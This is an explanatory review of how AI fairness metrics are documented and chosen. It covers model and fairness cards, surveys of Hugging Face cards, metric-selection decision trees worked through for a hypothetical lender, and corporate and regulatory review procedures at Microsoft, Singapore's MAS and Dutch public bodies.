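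IBM's FactSheets date from 2019 and describe an AI service, which may combine several models. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, note that FactSheets also cover explainability and security, which makes the form rather large. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in a comparison in *Position*, describe FactSheets' treatment of fairness and subgroup results as high-level. Covering the whole service is still useful for a lender whose decisions depend on both a fraud check and a repayment model, because equal true positive rates in the repayment model do not guarantee equal rates in the final decisions.

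BiMi Sheets, a form designed by Defrance and colleagues, document methods for reducing bias in a model. There are hundreds of these methods, and a developer who picks one often also picks a fairness metric. The sheet has six sections, on metadata, the method, its place in the development process, the type of fairness, practical constraints and tested uses. The fairness section names the definition that the method enforces, explains how to calculate it and states whether the method guarantees the result. When Defrance and colleagues checked the online documentation of 20 methods from five software toolkits, they could not find the fairness notion for three methods, and for two others a reader would need advanced knowledge to deduce it.

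A lender could learn from a BiMi Sheet that a method equalises true positive rates, but not whether that is the right aim for loans, because the sheet describes the method without reference to any particular decision. Defrance and colleagues stress that a method suited to one context may be inappropriate in another.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a format for reporting AI test results in general. It is the clearest case of documentation that records a score without the reason for choosing the metric. The fields cover the metric's name, its unit, its lowest and highest possible values, whether a lower score is better, and how to calculate and interpret it. No field records why the evaluator chose it. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out items that seldom appear in published documents because they expected evaluators to resist filling them in. That is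 sensible for a system that collects most of its information automatically, but the reason for choosing a metric may well be one of those items.

Fairness Cards, the form that Vladimirova and colleagues propose, are for generative models, which write text or make images. Such a model has no single set of decisions to count, so the result depends on what the evaluator asks it. The card has eight mandatory fields:

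- the model and the product built on it
- intended use
- the harms in scope, and whose perspective defines them
- protected attributes and their combinations
- the test procedure
- metrics and decision rules
- steps taken to reduce bias, and their costs
- monitoring after release

The test procedure includes the prompt families (different kinds of request used to draw out similar content), the decoding settings (which control how randomly the model picks words) and the treatment of refusals. An evaluator who discards refusals could find that a chatbot writes equally politely about every group and miss that it refuses requests about one group more often.

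Vladimirova and colleagues tested how much these details matter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. They asked it to write about a man or a woman, Christian or Muslim, in one of four occupations. They used four prompt families: a description of a job applicant, a story, an account of a workplace incident and a personnel memo. With five paraphrases, two decoding settings and five random seeds for each combination, they collected 3,200 texts. They counted the texts that contained any of 12 words they associated with stereotypes, such as "submissive" and "fanatical".

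The highest rate among the four groups was 6.5% for job applicants, 23% for stories, 13% for workplace incidents and 4% for memos. Under a rule that flags any rate above 5%, an evaluator who used only stories would flag all four groups, and one who used only memos would flag none. The list also contains "quiet" and "traditional", which a story can easily use without stereotyping anyone, so the rate for stories may overstate the problem.

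The choice of metric also changes which category looks worst in these data. Stories look worst by the highest rate, which measures how common the words are in the worst-affected group but not how differently the model treats the groups. Workplace incidents look worst by the gap between the highest and lowest group. Calculated from the same results, that gap was 11.5 points for workplace incidents, 9.5 for stories, 6 for job applicants and 3.5 for memos.

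A Fairness Card would list all the settings behind these figures. Evaluators also give reasons on the form, but mostly for choices other than the metric: why they tested certain attributes, and how they justify the pass threshold unless they registered it in advance. The completed card for Qwen includes reasons for using a 5% limit and for reporting the worst-affected group as well as the average, but doesn't explain why counting 12 words is a good measure of stereotyping.

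Vladimirova and colleagues also completed a card for an imaginary chatbot. Both cards exclude allocative harms, which arise when a system affects who gets jobs, credit or services. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would therefore need a separate record for its lending decisions, which affect its customers most. The researchers acknowledge this limit and add that a developer could still manipulate the results by choosing prompts that make the system look good.

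### A specimen entry for the lender

The following entry shows what a lender could write about the earlier example. The staff, dates and cut-off are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve or refuse applications for personal loans, using a model that predicts repayment. |
| Affected groups | Applicants in groups A and B. We do not record disability, so we cannot compare applicants by it. |
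| Metric | Equal opportunity: the difference between the groups' true positive rates. |
| Reason | A person who would have repaid and is refused loses the loan and may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher price. We consider this the most serious error for applicants, and the risk of it should not depend on a person's group. |
| Rejected alternatives | **Demographic parity.** About 50% of applicants in A would repay, and 20% in B. Approving half of each group would lead to at least 300 defaults per 1,000 applications in B. Approving a fifth of each would mean refusing at least 300 repayers per 1,000 applications in A. **Equalized odds.** If we approved 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups, half of the loans in B would default. **Predictive parity.** This tells us whether an approval is equally reliable in each group, but not how many good applicants we refuse. We report it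 without setting a limit. |
| Threshold | We approve applicants with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 60%, the point at which we expect to break even. The gap in true positive rates must be no more than 0.05, and its whole 95% confidence interval must lie within that limit. |
| Result | True positive rates are 0.80 in both groups. The gap is 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.07, so **we have not yet shown that the model meets the limit**. False positive rates are 0.20 in A and 0.05 in B. Selection rates are 0.50 and 0.20. Four-fifths of approvals are correct in both groups. |
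| Data limits | The test covers 1,000 applicants per group whose later repayment we know, from our own records or another lender's. People whom every lender refused are missing. Group B includes only 200 repayers. |
| Owner | Head of personal lending, who answers for the choice of metric. |
| Date | Metric chosen on 2 March 2026. Results added on 20 April 2026. Next test due when we have outcomes for 1,750 applicants per group. |

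The confidence interval uses the formula from the discussion of dataset size, with 500 repayers in A and 200 in B. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.16/500 + 0.16/200), or about 0.07. With 1,750 applicants per group and the same repayment rates, the margin would be just under 0.05.

If the form had required only a number, the lender could have written "true positive rate gap: 0.00", and a reader would have seen a perfect score but not the uncertainty or the large difference in selection rates. The full entry lets a reader disagree with the lender on specific grounds. Someone might argue that the false positive rate should have a limit too, because a default can damage the borrower's finances as well as the lender's. A housing charity might object that it worries most about the people whom every lender refused.

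A model card can record nearly all of this. Mitchell and colleagues ask for the reason for choosing the metric, the alternatives and the threshold, and for the person or organisation that developed the model. They do not ask who is accountable for the choice of metric, and in a bank that may well be someone other than the developer.

### What published cards contain

Most evidence on real model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and each model's description page serves as its card. The largest study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), used software to look for standard sections in every card on the site. *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024) examined a sample by hand. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 cards by how thoroughly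 they covered each topic. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 43 ethical requirements drawn largely from published guidelines.

| Study | Sample | What counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | All 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022 | Keywords that indicate a section | Limitations section in 17.4%, evaluation section in 15.4%, training section in 74.3% |
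| Pepe and colleagues | 389 heavily downloaded models, February 2023 | Any description of bias, according to human readers | Bias information in 18% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards for varied models | Any mention, then graded as detailed or superficial | Bias and fairness in about 60%, often superficially; evaluation metrics in over 90% |
| Puhlfürß and colleagues | Five cards that earlier studies had praised and five for trending models | Presence of each ethical requirement | Developers stress capability and reliability and tend to overlook fairness |

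The 18% comes from the 389 models that Pepe and colleagues coded for bias by hand, though it is sometimes given as a share of all 159,132 models on which they collected data. They chose the most downloaded models for each type of task because they wanted to study models that people use. The median model in their sample had 148,329 downloads, compared with a median of zero for the whole site.

Popular models tend to have better cards. Liang and colleagues found a limitations section in 39% of cards for the 100 most downloaded models, compared with 17.4% of all cards, and an evaluation section in 47%, compared with 15.4%. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a similar result from Jones and colleagues, who scored documentation from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher than the bottom 1,000. One would therefore expect Pepe and colleagues to report a much higher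 figure than Liang and colleagues.

The two figures are close because they count different things. A limitations section can cover any kind of limitation, such as the longest text a model can process. Liang and colleagues' software detected limits of the data in 30.1% of these sections and limits of the model in 27.2%, and only some of those passages concerned bias. Even if no section covered both topics, at most 10% of all cards would have a limitations section that covered either one. Pepe and colleagues counted only bias, but in any part of the card.

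The denominators differ too. Liang and colleagues' percentages leave out models with no card, which were more than half of the 74,970 models on the site. About 7% of all models had a limitations section. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, however, so missing cards affect users less than the number of models without one suggests.

The 60% in Mamirov and colleagues' review seems to be higher mainly because they counted even a vague sentence as a mention. They describe their 100 cards as covering varied types and sizes of model but say little about how they picked them, so the figure may not hold for the whole site. Their cards are also about three years newer than those in the largest study.

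How researchers search for a topic also affects how often they find it. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 52 for evaluation alone. A keyword search will miss some of these, which may help explain why one study found evaluation in 15.4% of cards and another in over 90%. Counts can also be too high, because software can fill in a section that no developer has thought about. Liang and colleagues found that model-building tools had apparently written 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact.

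Evaluation sections rarely amount to fairness reports. Liang and colleagues detected results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, and these tended to be averages over a whole test set, which can hide errors in particular groups. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), an analysis of 378 cards from July 2022, also found that metrics, caveats and recommendations were sparse. Puhlfürß and colleagues found information about the quality of data, training and results in all ten of their cards, but few descriptions of the factors that affect accuracy. Without those factors, a reader has no groups to compare. Ten cards are too few to support a percentage, but half of them came from a list of good examples, which makes the lack of attention to fairness more notable.

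The longer documents published by the largest AI developers are not necessarily more informative about fairness. Vladimirova and colleagues note that the reports on Mixtral and GPT-5 include results from BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, while the report on DeepSeek 3 contains little or nothing on bias. They found the evidence in such reports hard to compare because the test procedures were often unclear.

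Reuel and colleagues found the same weakness in test results of all kinds. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric they examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median test had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether such a difference comes from the model or from the test.

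None of these studies counts how many cards explain why the developer chose one fairness metric over another. Under Mamirov and colleagues' grading, a card could earn "detailed" for bias and fairness by listing specific metrics without a reason for any of them. The 18% and the 60% therefore show only how often cards raise the subject of bias. To count the cards that justify their metric, researchers would have to read those that compare groups and record whether each one names the decision, gives a reason for the metric and mentions an alternative that the developer rejected.

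## Procedures for choosing a metric from the application

Developers who have to justify their choice of fairness metric need a way to choose one from dozens based on the facts of the application. Several teams have made decision trees in which the user answers questions about the decision and the data until only one or a few metrics remain. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp have proposed a slower, philosophical method that starts from what people need a concept of fairness for. Either method produces a series of answers that a developer can copy into a model card.

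### Three decision trees

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) presents a toolkit that calculates selection and error rates for each group. Before releasing it, the team asked data scientists and policymakers to try it on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on connecting them to the problem at hand, so the team worked with policymakers to design a decision tree for choosing a metric. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) sets out the whole tree for people who build the city's systems.

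Users first choose whether to compare groups by their representation among the people selected or by the errors the system makes about each group. Those who choose errors then say whether they trust the labels and whether the intervention is punitive, such as an inspection that can lead to a fine, or assistive, such as help with housing.

| Answers on the Aequitas tree | Metric to compare across groups |
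|---|---|
| Representation, with the same number of people from each group | Number selected |
| Representation, in proportion to group size | Selection rate (demographic parity) |
| Errors, but the labels are not trustworthy | Counterfactual fairness: would the decision change if the person's protected attribute were different? |
| Punitive, concerned about everyone in the group | False positives as a share of the whole group |
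| Punitive, concerned about people who receive the intervention | False discovery rate |
| Punitive, concerned about people who did not warrant it | False positive rate |
| Assistive, with help for only a small fraction of those in need | Recall, another name for the true positive rate |
| Assistive, with help for most, concerned about everyone | False negatives as a share of the whole group |
| Assistive, with help for most, concerned about people who get no help | False omission rate |
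| Assistive, with help for most, concerned about people in need | False negative rate |

Recall and the false negative rate sum to one, so two groups with equal recall also have equal false negative rates. Listing them separately still makes sense because Aequitas compares groups by ratios. If a programme reaches 2% of the people in need in one group and 1% in another, the ratio of the recalls is 0.5, an obvious disparity, but the false negative rates are 98% and 99%, and their ratio is close to 1.

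In one of their own case studies, Saleiro and colleagues reasoned sensibly but chose an unhelpful metric. A US city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend within six months, out of about 400,000. Because the help was assistive, the researchers focused on false negatives and chose the false omission rate, the share of unselected people who reoffended. It was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people. With so few places, this rate is almost the same as the group's base rate. The published figures imply that the data covered about 90,000 African Americans, of whom roughly 5,000 reoffended without being selected. If the city had given all 150 places to African Americans who would reoffend, their rate would have fallen only to about 5.5%. The tree in Amsterdam's handbook would lead to recall here, which the city could actually change by selecting different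 people.

It can also be hard to tell whether an intervention is punitive or assistive. In another case study, a police department used a model to pick officers for extra training or counselling, which an officer might welcome or regard as a black mark. Saleiro and colleagues examined both false positives and false negatives.

Ruf and Detyniecki created the Fairness Compass at the insurance company AXA and described it in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021). Users first state whether a law, regulation or internal policy calls for more equal outcomes. If so, they can choose equal numbers or equal proportions. If ten women and two men apply for a job, equal numbers could mean interviewing two women and two men, while equal proportions could mean interviewing five women and one man.

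Without such a policy, users must decide whether a difference in base rates is real and should affect the result, or comes from faulty data or past injustice. Ruf and Detyniecki point out that 99% of breast cancer occurs in women, and that a fair diagnostic system should reflect this. A gap between ethnic groups in college admission exams might instead result from unequal opportunities. Users who decide to treat the base rates as equal are left with metrics that compare selection rates.

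Everyone else considers whether the true outcomes are reliably known. If they are not, and nobody can correct the labels, Ruf and Detyniecki again advise comparing selection rates. Users can allow for a legitimate difference, such as hours worked when estimating salaries, by comparing people who are alike in that respect. If the outcomes are reliable, users choose between precision (another name for PPV) and recall. Precision generally matters more when a positive prediction harms people, and recall when it helps them. Users then consider whether the system produces a score or a yes-or-no answer, and which errors matter most. These choices lead users who chose precision to calibration or predictive parity, and those who chose recall to equalized odds, equal opportunity or a similar metric. In the online version, users can highlight their path and attach a reason to each answer.

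The flowchart by Barr and colleagues has twelve criteria. Users first decide whether to assess the data or the model's predictions, though the flowchart covers only predictions. They then identify the type of model. If it sorts people into classes, users who suspect that the data are biased go on to group metrics, while others can check whether similar individuals receive similar predictions. If equity is required, which Barr and colleagues consider common in hiring, the flowchart leads directly to demographic parity. Otherwise, users should switch from yes-or-no predictions to scores if base rates differ greatly between groups. The remaining choices are about precision and recall, which type of error is more serious, and whether the dataset contains similar numbers of positive and negative outcomes.

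These procedures give conflicting advice for when labels may be unreliable. Aequitas and the Compass steer users away from error rates. Barr and colleagues instead recommend group metrics when the data may be biased, because most group metrics compare predictions with recorded outcomes. That advice is risky because the recorded outcomes may themselves be biased, as in the earlier example, where uneven policing made equal false positive rates look unequal.

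Three procedures can recommend three different metrics for predicting reoffending. Ruf and Detyniecki note that a new offence lies in the future and may never be detected, so their rules favour comparing selection rates. Barr and colleagues arrive at balanced group AUC, which compares groups by how well the scores rank reoffenders above other people in the same group. The City of Amsterdam treats the prediction as punitive and compares false positives.

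### Running the lender through the trees

Suppose the lender in the earlier example has no policy of equalising loans, accepts the two groups' repayment rates as real and trusts its outcome data. It thinks the worst error is refusing someone who would have repaid. On the Compass, these answers lead through recall to equal opportunity, and Ruf and Detyniecki also suggest recall for loans. On the Aequitas tree, the lender would choose errors, trusted labels and an assistive intervention. It approves 80% of the people who would repay, so it reaches most of those in need. The path therefore ends at the false negative rate, which agrees with the Compass result, and the lender passes on this metric.

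The agreement depends on each of these answers. The next table shows the effect of changing one answer at a time and applying the resulting metric to the same 2,000 applications.

| Lender's view | Tree | Metric | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Both | True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The gap in repayment reflects past exclusion from credit | Compass | Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |
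| Lending is high-risk, so both types of error matter | Compass | False positive rate as well as true positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The main concern is refused applicants | Aequitas | False omission rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The main concern is everyone who applies | Aequitas | False negatives as a share of the group | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| A loan can hurt people, and the main concern is those who get one | Aequitas | False discovery rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |

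A sensible person could hold any of these views. The choice of metric also affects which group seems to have a grievance. Group B seems to have one if the metric is selection rate, because its members get fewer loans, but group A does if the metric is false omission rate, because its refused applicants are four times as likely as B's to be people who would have repaid. A strict user of the Compass might not reach recall at all, since a real lender does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

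Barr and colleagues' flowchart leads to a different metric, balanced group AUPRC, which compares the area under each group's precision-recall curve, a summary of precision at every level of recall. The lender would switch to scores because the base rates differ by 30 points. It would then choose balanced group AUPRC because Barr and colleagues emphasise recall for loans and the dataset is unbalanced, since only 700 of the 2,000 applicants would repay. This metric is sensitive to base rates, although Barr and colleagues say that score-based measures ignore the disparities that unequal base rates cause. A model that ranked applicants at random would score about 0.50 in group A and 0.20 in group B, because those are the base rates, so the lender would find a large gap even though the model had no predictive value. AUC does not have this problem, because a random ranking scores 0.50 in both groups.

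The meaning of "positive" also causes confusion. Barr and colleagues say that predicting loan repayment calls for recall because incorrect predictions can be very costly. But wrongly predicting that a loan will be repaid lowers precision if "positive" means repayment, and recall if it means default. Two teams could therefore both choose recall and measure different errors. Metric names vary too. Amsterdam's handbook uses "Positive Predictive Value" for the selection rate, although the term usually means precision. A record of the choice should define the positive outcome and give the metric's formula.

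The order of the questions can also hide value judgements. Choosing errors over representation is probably the most contested step on the Aequitas tree, yet it comes first and rules out demographic parity. Saleiro and colleagues assume that the decision maker has settled such policy matters at the start of the project. A user who has not thought about them can finish the tree without considering why the base rates differ. The Compass covers that issue directly, but only for organisations without a policy on equal outcomes, which may lack one simply because nobody has discussed it.

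The designers do not claim that their procedures settle which metric to use. Ruf and Detyniecki say that other answers are possible even for their own example of insurance fraud. Barr and colleagues warn that their flowchart may be too prescriptive for some cases and that it relies mostly on Western literature. A tree is most useful for finding out which answers the choice of metric depends on. The lender could run its case through two trees and record each answer that would have changed the metric, so that a critic could dispute those specific answers.

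### From the concept of fairness to a metric

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, argue that reporting every fairness metric in a model card does not avoid the need to choose, because someone still has to decide whether the results are acceptable. A bank cannot equalise every metric, so approving its system means giving some metrics more weight than others. Full reporting can help outsiders notice a badly chosen metric, but it does not explain the choice.

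Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's procedure draws on conceptual engineering, a branch of philosophy that evaluates concepts and tries to improve them. It distinguishes a concept, such as fairness, from the more specific conceptions people have of it. The user first identifies the concept's normative function, which is the reason the concept is worth having. For fairness, they suggest that this function is to guide how people treat one another and so promote social harmony and trust. People can use a concept in ways that differ from its normative function. For example, a society might use talk of justice to keep a marginalised group down. The user then selects the conception that best serves the function in the given setting, breaks it into measurable elements, and justifies the elements and their weights.

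For loans, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible. On this principle, a bank should choose the metric that most closely tracks the finances of the worst-off group. They argue that this is the false positive rate, because a loan that the borrower cannot repay does more damage than any other outcome. In medical diagnosis, the same reasoning may favour the false negative rate, since a missed illness goes untreated, but this depends on the disease and on how well doctors can limit the harm from false alarms.

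Hiring is different because Rawls gives fair equality of opportunity priority over the benefit to the worst-off. Social background should therefore have no effect on a person's chance of getting a job, so Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend causal metrics, which estimate that effect. Barr and colleagues' flowchart leads to demographic parity for sorting CVs, so the two procedures give different results here as well. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp question whether demographic parity is enough, because an employer could satisfy it by drawing names in a lottery, and most people would expect a fair process to consider merit. They suggest adding a measure of whether the people selected do the job well.

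A group metric can also miss unfair treatment by a model that appears to base its decisions on merit. Ferrara describes how a model could favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out and the selection rates match. To detect this, he and his colleagues calculate how much each feature contributed to each decision, then train a second model to predict people's protected attribute from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

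The insurance case comes from Baumann and Loi, who see insurance as a form of solidarity. Under risk solidarity, members share costs whatever their individual risks, as in many health schemes. Under chance solidarity, people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, as in car insurance. Suppose two groups of equal size have average claims of €400 and €600 a year. A single premium of €500 would be fair under risk solidarity but unfair under chance solidarity, because members of the first group would each pay €100 a year towards the higher risks of the second. Chance solidarity corresponds to a form of predictive parity, which requires people who pay the same premium to have the same expected claims, whichever group they belong to.

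This justification is better than those most trees produce because each metric follows from a stated view of what the service is for. The choice of conception is its weak point, since social harmony is so broad an aim that supporters of equal shares, merit or Rawls could all claim to serve it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the original argument for using Rawls appealed only to his influence. They also note that the worst-off might do better if other policyholders subsidised their risks more than chance solidarity allows. They expect such disputes to remain difficult and advise assessors to state which conception they adopted and why.

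### Should lenders equalise false positive rates?

The claim about loans can be tested on the lending example, where the false positive rate is four times as high in group A as in group B, but a fifth of borrowers default in both groups. Group B has 40 defaults per 1,000 applicants, compared with 100 in group A. If defaults are the harm that matters, group B is no worse off than group A by either measure.

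The false positive rate gives a different impression because it divides bad loans by everyone who would not have repaid, including people who never received a loan. That denominator is 800 in B and 500 in A. Barr and colleagues describe Grant's example of the same effect in criminal justice. A tool labels all professional thieves high-risk and all amateurs low-risk, and 90% of professionals and 10% of amateurs reoffend. The false positive rate is 53% in a group of 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, but 1% in a group of 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. The tool applies the same accurate rule to both groups, so the difference comes entirely from their mix of professionals and amateurs.

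To see what equal false positive rates would do to group B, suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. The average change per applicant is then:

selection rate × [PPV × 50 − (1 − PPV) × 100]

For group B this is 0.20 × (0.80 × 50 − 0.20 × 100), or a gain of 4 points.

| Policy | Repaid loans in B | Defaults in B | Average change in B's scores |
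|---|---|---|---|
| Current lending | 160 | 40 | +4 |
| Equal false positive rates, raising B's to 0.20 | 160 | 160 | −8 |
| Equal false positive rates, lowering A's to 0.05 | 160 | 40 | +4 |
| Equal selection rates of 0.50 | 200 at most | 300 at least | −20 at best |

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp are right that demographic parity could harm group B here, but equalising false positive rates would either harm B too or leave it unchanged. They add that the rates should ideally be low as well as equal, which would favour lowering A's rate. By the earlier arithmetic, that could deny loans to 300 people in A who would have repaid them, without benefiting anyone in B.

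Their claim relies on a simulation by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. The model follows each group's average credit score through one round of lending, in which repayment raises a borrower's score and default lowers it. Liu and colleagues derived their results mathematically and then ran experiments with credit scores from 2003. They compared a lender that only maximised its return with lenders that also had to equalise either selection rates or true positive rates across groups. Either constraint could cause a group's average score to rise, stay the same or fall. In some settings, equalising selection rates lowered a group's average score but equalising true positive rates did not.

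These results support the warning about demographic parity. They do not support equal false positive rates, because that was not one of the two criteria. They also provide little evidence about long-term effects, since the model stops after one round.

Liu and colleagues also proved that the unconstrained lender never lowers a group's average score, provided that any loan worth making for the lender is also worth taking for the borrower. That condition does not always hold. At the 60% chance of repayment used as the cut-off in the lender's specimen record, the lender expects to break even, but a borrower would lose 10 points on average under the score changes assumed above.

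A lender can follow the Rawlsian argument without using the false positive rate. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say that if equal rates do not maximise the welfare of the worst-off group, the bank could try to maximise it directly. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) describes a similar proposal from Liu and colleagues to optimise the improvement in the disadvantaged group's scores instead of imposing a fairness metric afterwards. This would require the lender to estimate how a loan changes each borrower's position, and a credit score is only a proxy for financial well-being. A lender without such estimates could at least report the number of repaid loans and defaults in each group, which would have shown the problem with equal false positive rates.

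### When one model has many uses

All these procedures assume that the system makes one kind of decision, but a bank might use the same language model to sort loan applications, draft letters to customers and summarise complaints. Barr and colleagues left generative models out of their flowchart, noting that fairness measures for these models mostly evaluate responses to specific prompts.

*An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness in Large Language Model Use Cases* (Bouchard, 2024) proposed choosing metrics for each use, defined as a model together with the population of prompts it will receive. If the model classifies people, the developer can use group metrics much like those in Aequitas, including the distinction between punitive and assistive decisions. If it writes text, the developer checks for toxic language and stereotypes. When prompts mention a protected attribute,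 the developer also changes it, for example from "he" to "she", and compares the responses. If the model makes recommendations, the developer similarly compares the lists that different groups receive. Bouchard and colleagues later released LangFair, a software package that calculates these metrics from a model's responses to the user's own prompts.

Under this approach, the bank would compare error rates for loan decisions and, for customer service, the tone of otherwise identical letters. It could still miss different treatment if it checked prompts only for explicit mentions of a customer's background, because a name or dialect can also reveal that background.

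Choosing a model that does well on a general bias benchmark may not replace this work. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether benchmark scores carry over to more realistic use. They took three standard measures of gender bias about occupations, which rely on short responses to artificial prompts, and adapted them to longer tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing user personas and preparing English-language exercises. The standard scores had no significant correlation with scores on these RUTEd (realistic use and tangible effects) evaluations. The least biased model on a standard test was also the least biased in realistic use no more often than expected by chance.

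The study covered one type of bias and a small number of models, so it does not prove that every benchmark is uninformative. But the later experiment with Qwen found a similar problem within a single model, which passed or failed a 5% limit depending on whether the test used stories or personnel memos. To show that it treats customers alike in its letters, a bank would therefore need to test the model on prompts like the ones its staff will write, not just cite a general benchmark in its model card.

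## Who makes the choice and who reviews it

Someone still has to supply the answers that a decision tree or a philosophical argument depends on. At the lender, that could be the engineer who trains the model, the head of personal lending, a compliance officer or a group of borrowers, and they might well choose different metrics. Companies, regulators and governments have written procedures that assign this work. Most are clear about who must document a system and who must approve it, but less clear about who must justify the metric. Consulting the people affected is usually optional.

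### From proposal to release at Microsoft

In June 2022, Microsoft (2022) published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, which set requirements for its product teams. One fairness goal covered quality of service, for example whether speech recognition works about equally well for different groups. Another covered systems that allocate resources or opportunities in areas such as finance, employment and housing. If the lender adopted the standard, its loan model would fall under the allocation goal.

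| Step | Requirement in the 2022 Standard | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The team identifies the groups at risk, including combinations of characteristics, and documents its metrics and test data | The modelling team proposes how to compare groups A and B |
| Consultation | Microsoft recommended working with members of these groups but did not require it | The team can skip talking to borrowers |
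| Approval | Reviewers approve an impact assessment before development starts | Reviewers approve the model's purpose and the list of groups |
| Limit | The team sets a maximum difference between groups for each metric | The team decides how far approval rates may differ |
| Missed limit | The team reconsiders the data and design, consults a lawyer and records any factors that justify the remaining gap | The team cites the groups' different repayment rates |
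| Disclosure | The team publishes any remaining differences for customers | The lender publishes the gap in approval rates |
| New review | Reviewers look at the assessment again at least once a year, when the system gains a new use and before each new release stage | Using the model for mortgages would trigger a review |

For allocation systems, Microsoft required teams to document "the target maximum difference (absolute or relative) between the rates" at which groups receive resources. These are selection rates, so Microsoft had in effect made demographic parity the default comparison and left each team to decide how large a gap to allow. The Standard did not require teams to explain why they had chosen that limit, or why any additional metric suited the application. The lender's gap of 30 points would exceed almost any limit, so the lender would have to rely on the factors it offered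 as justification.

The reviewers might have given their approval without seeing the metric. The fairness goals required teams to record the groups in the impact assessment, and Microsoft's template included prompts to rank these groups and explain how each goal applied. But the goals did not require teams to record the metric or its limit there.

It is also unclear who could have stopped a release on fairness grounds. Nothing in the fairness goals barred a team from releasing a system that missed its limit, although other parts of the company's compliance process may have. The closest thing to a veto was a review by the company's Office of Responsible AI, for some sensitive uses with stricter quality requirements. If a system failed those requirements, the Office reviewed the results and decided how to proceed.

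Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard (Lagonsin, 2026, *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*). According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new version has separate chapters for developing and deploying AI, with extra requirements for situations such as the use of AI agents. Employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software directs them to the relevant requirements. A system needs a Sensitive Use review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury or restrict human rights. A lending model would probably need a review on the first ground.

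The company handled more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% were for systems built for particular customers, and 10% of those related to financial services, which suggests about 13 cases. The report's detailed examples are image generators, an office agent and a health assistant. Their reviews focused on harmful content, malicious instructions and unreliable answers rather than gaps between groups, so a team working on loans could not use them to guide its choice of fairness metric.

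### Singapore asks firms to state their fairness objectives

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, puts more of the ethical choice in writing. In 2018 it issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Between 2020 and 2023, MAS and a consortium of companies produced the Veritas method and toolkit to help firms apply the principles, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*.

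Gradient Institute's *Assessing AI fairness in finance* describes a method in which a system's owner first states what the system's fairness objectives should be, a step it calls "staking a claim". The method does not prescribe a metric because each metric reflects an ethical position, and no general procedure could specify the right one for every system. Firms concentrate on the system's harms and benefits, and assess riskier systems more thoroughly. They also identify the personal attributes that matter and look for unintentional bias, according to the MAS announcement republished by Mondo Visione.

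The lender could claim that applicants who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in either group. That claim leads to equal opportunity as the metric, and a critic could dispute it without knowing statistics. The weakness is that the system's owner also sets the standard for judging it. The lender's model already satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity, so it would pass under a claim that led to either metric. A reviewer therefore needs the authority to reject the claim as well as check the calculation.

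MAS has added broader guidelines on managing the risks of AI. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* describes the November 2025 draft as a complement to the earlier principles. Fintech News Singapore reported that the draft made boards and senior managers responsible for oversight and listed fairness among the areas that needed controls. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They take effect a year later, and firms can phase them in and adapt them to their risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes that the guidelines cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including agents. Making a board responsible for fairness controls does not determine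 which metric to use, so a bank would still need something like the Veritas claim.

### Public bodies and internal auditors

Governments have their own forms for public agencies. One is the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment, which researchers at Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. Officials, technical staff, lawyers and others discuss why the agency wants an algorithm, what data and method it will use, and how staff will act on the output. They then work through seven steps on fundamental rights, which include assessing how seriously the algorithm would interfere with a right, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefits justify the interference. This process could expose a bad reason for choosing a fairness metric, but the assessment does not prescribe which metric to use.

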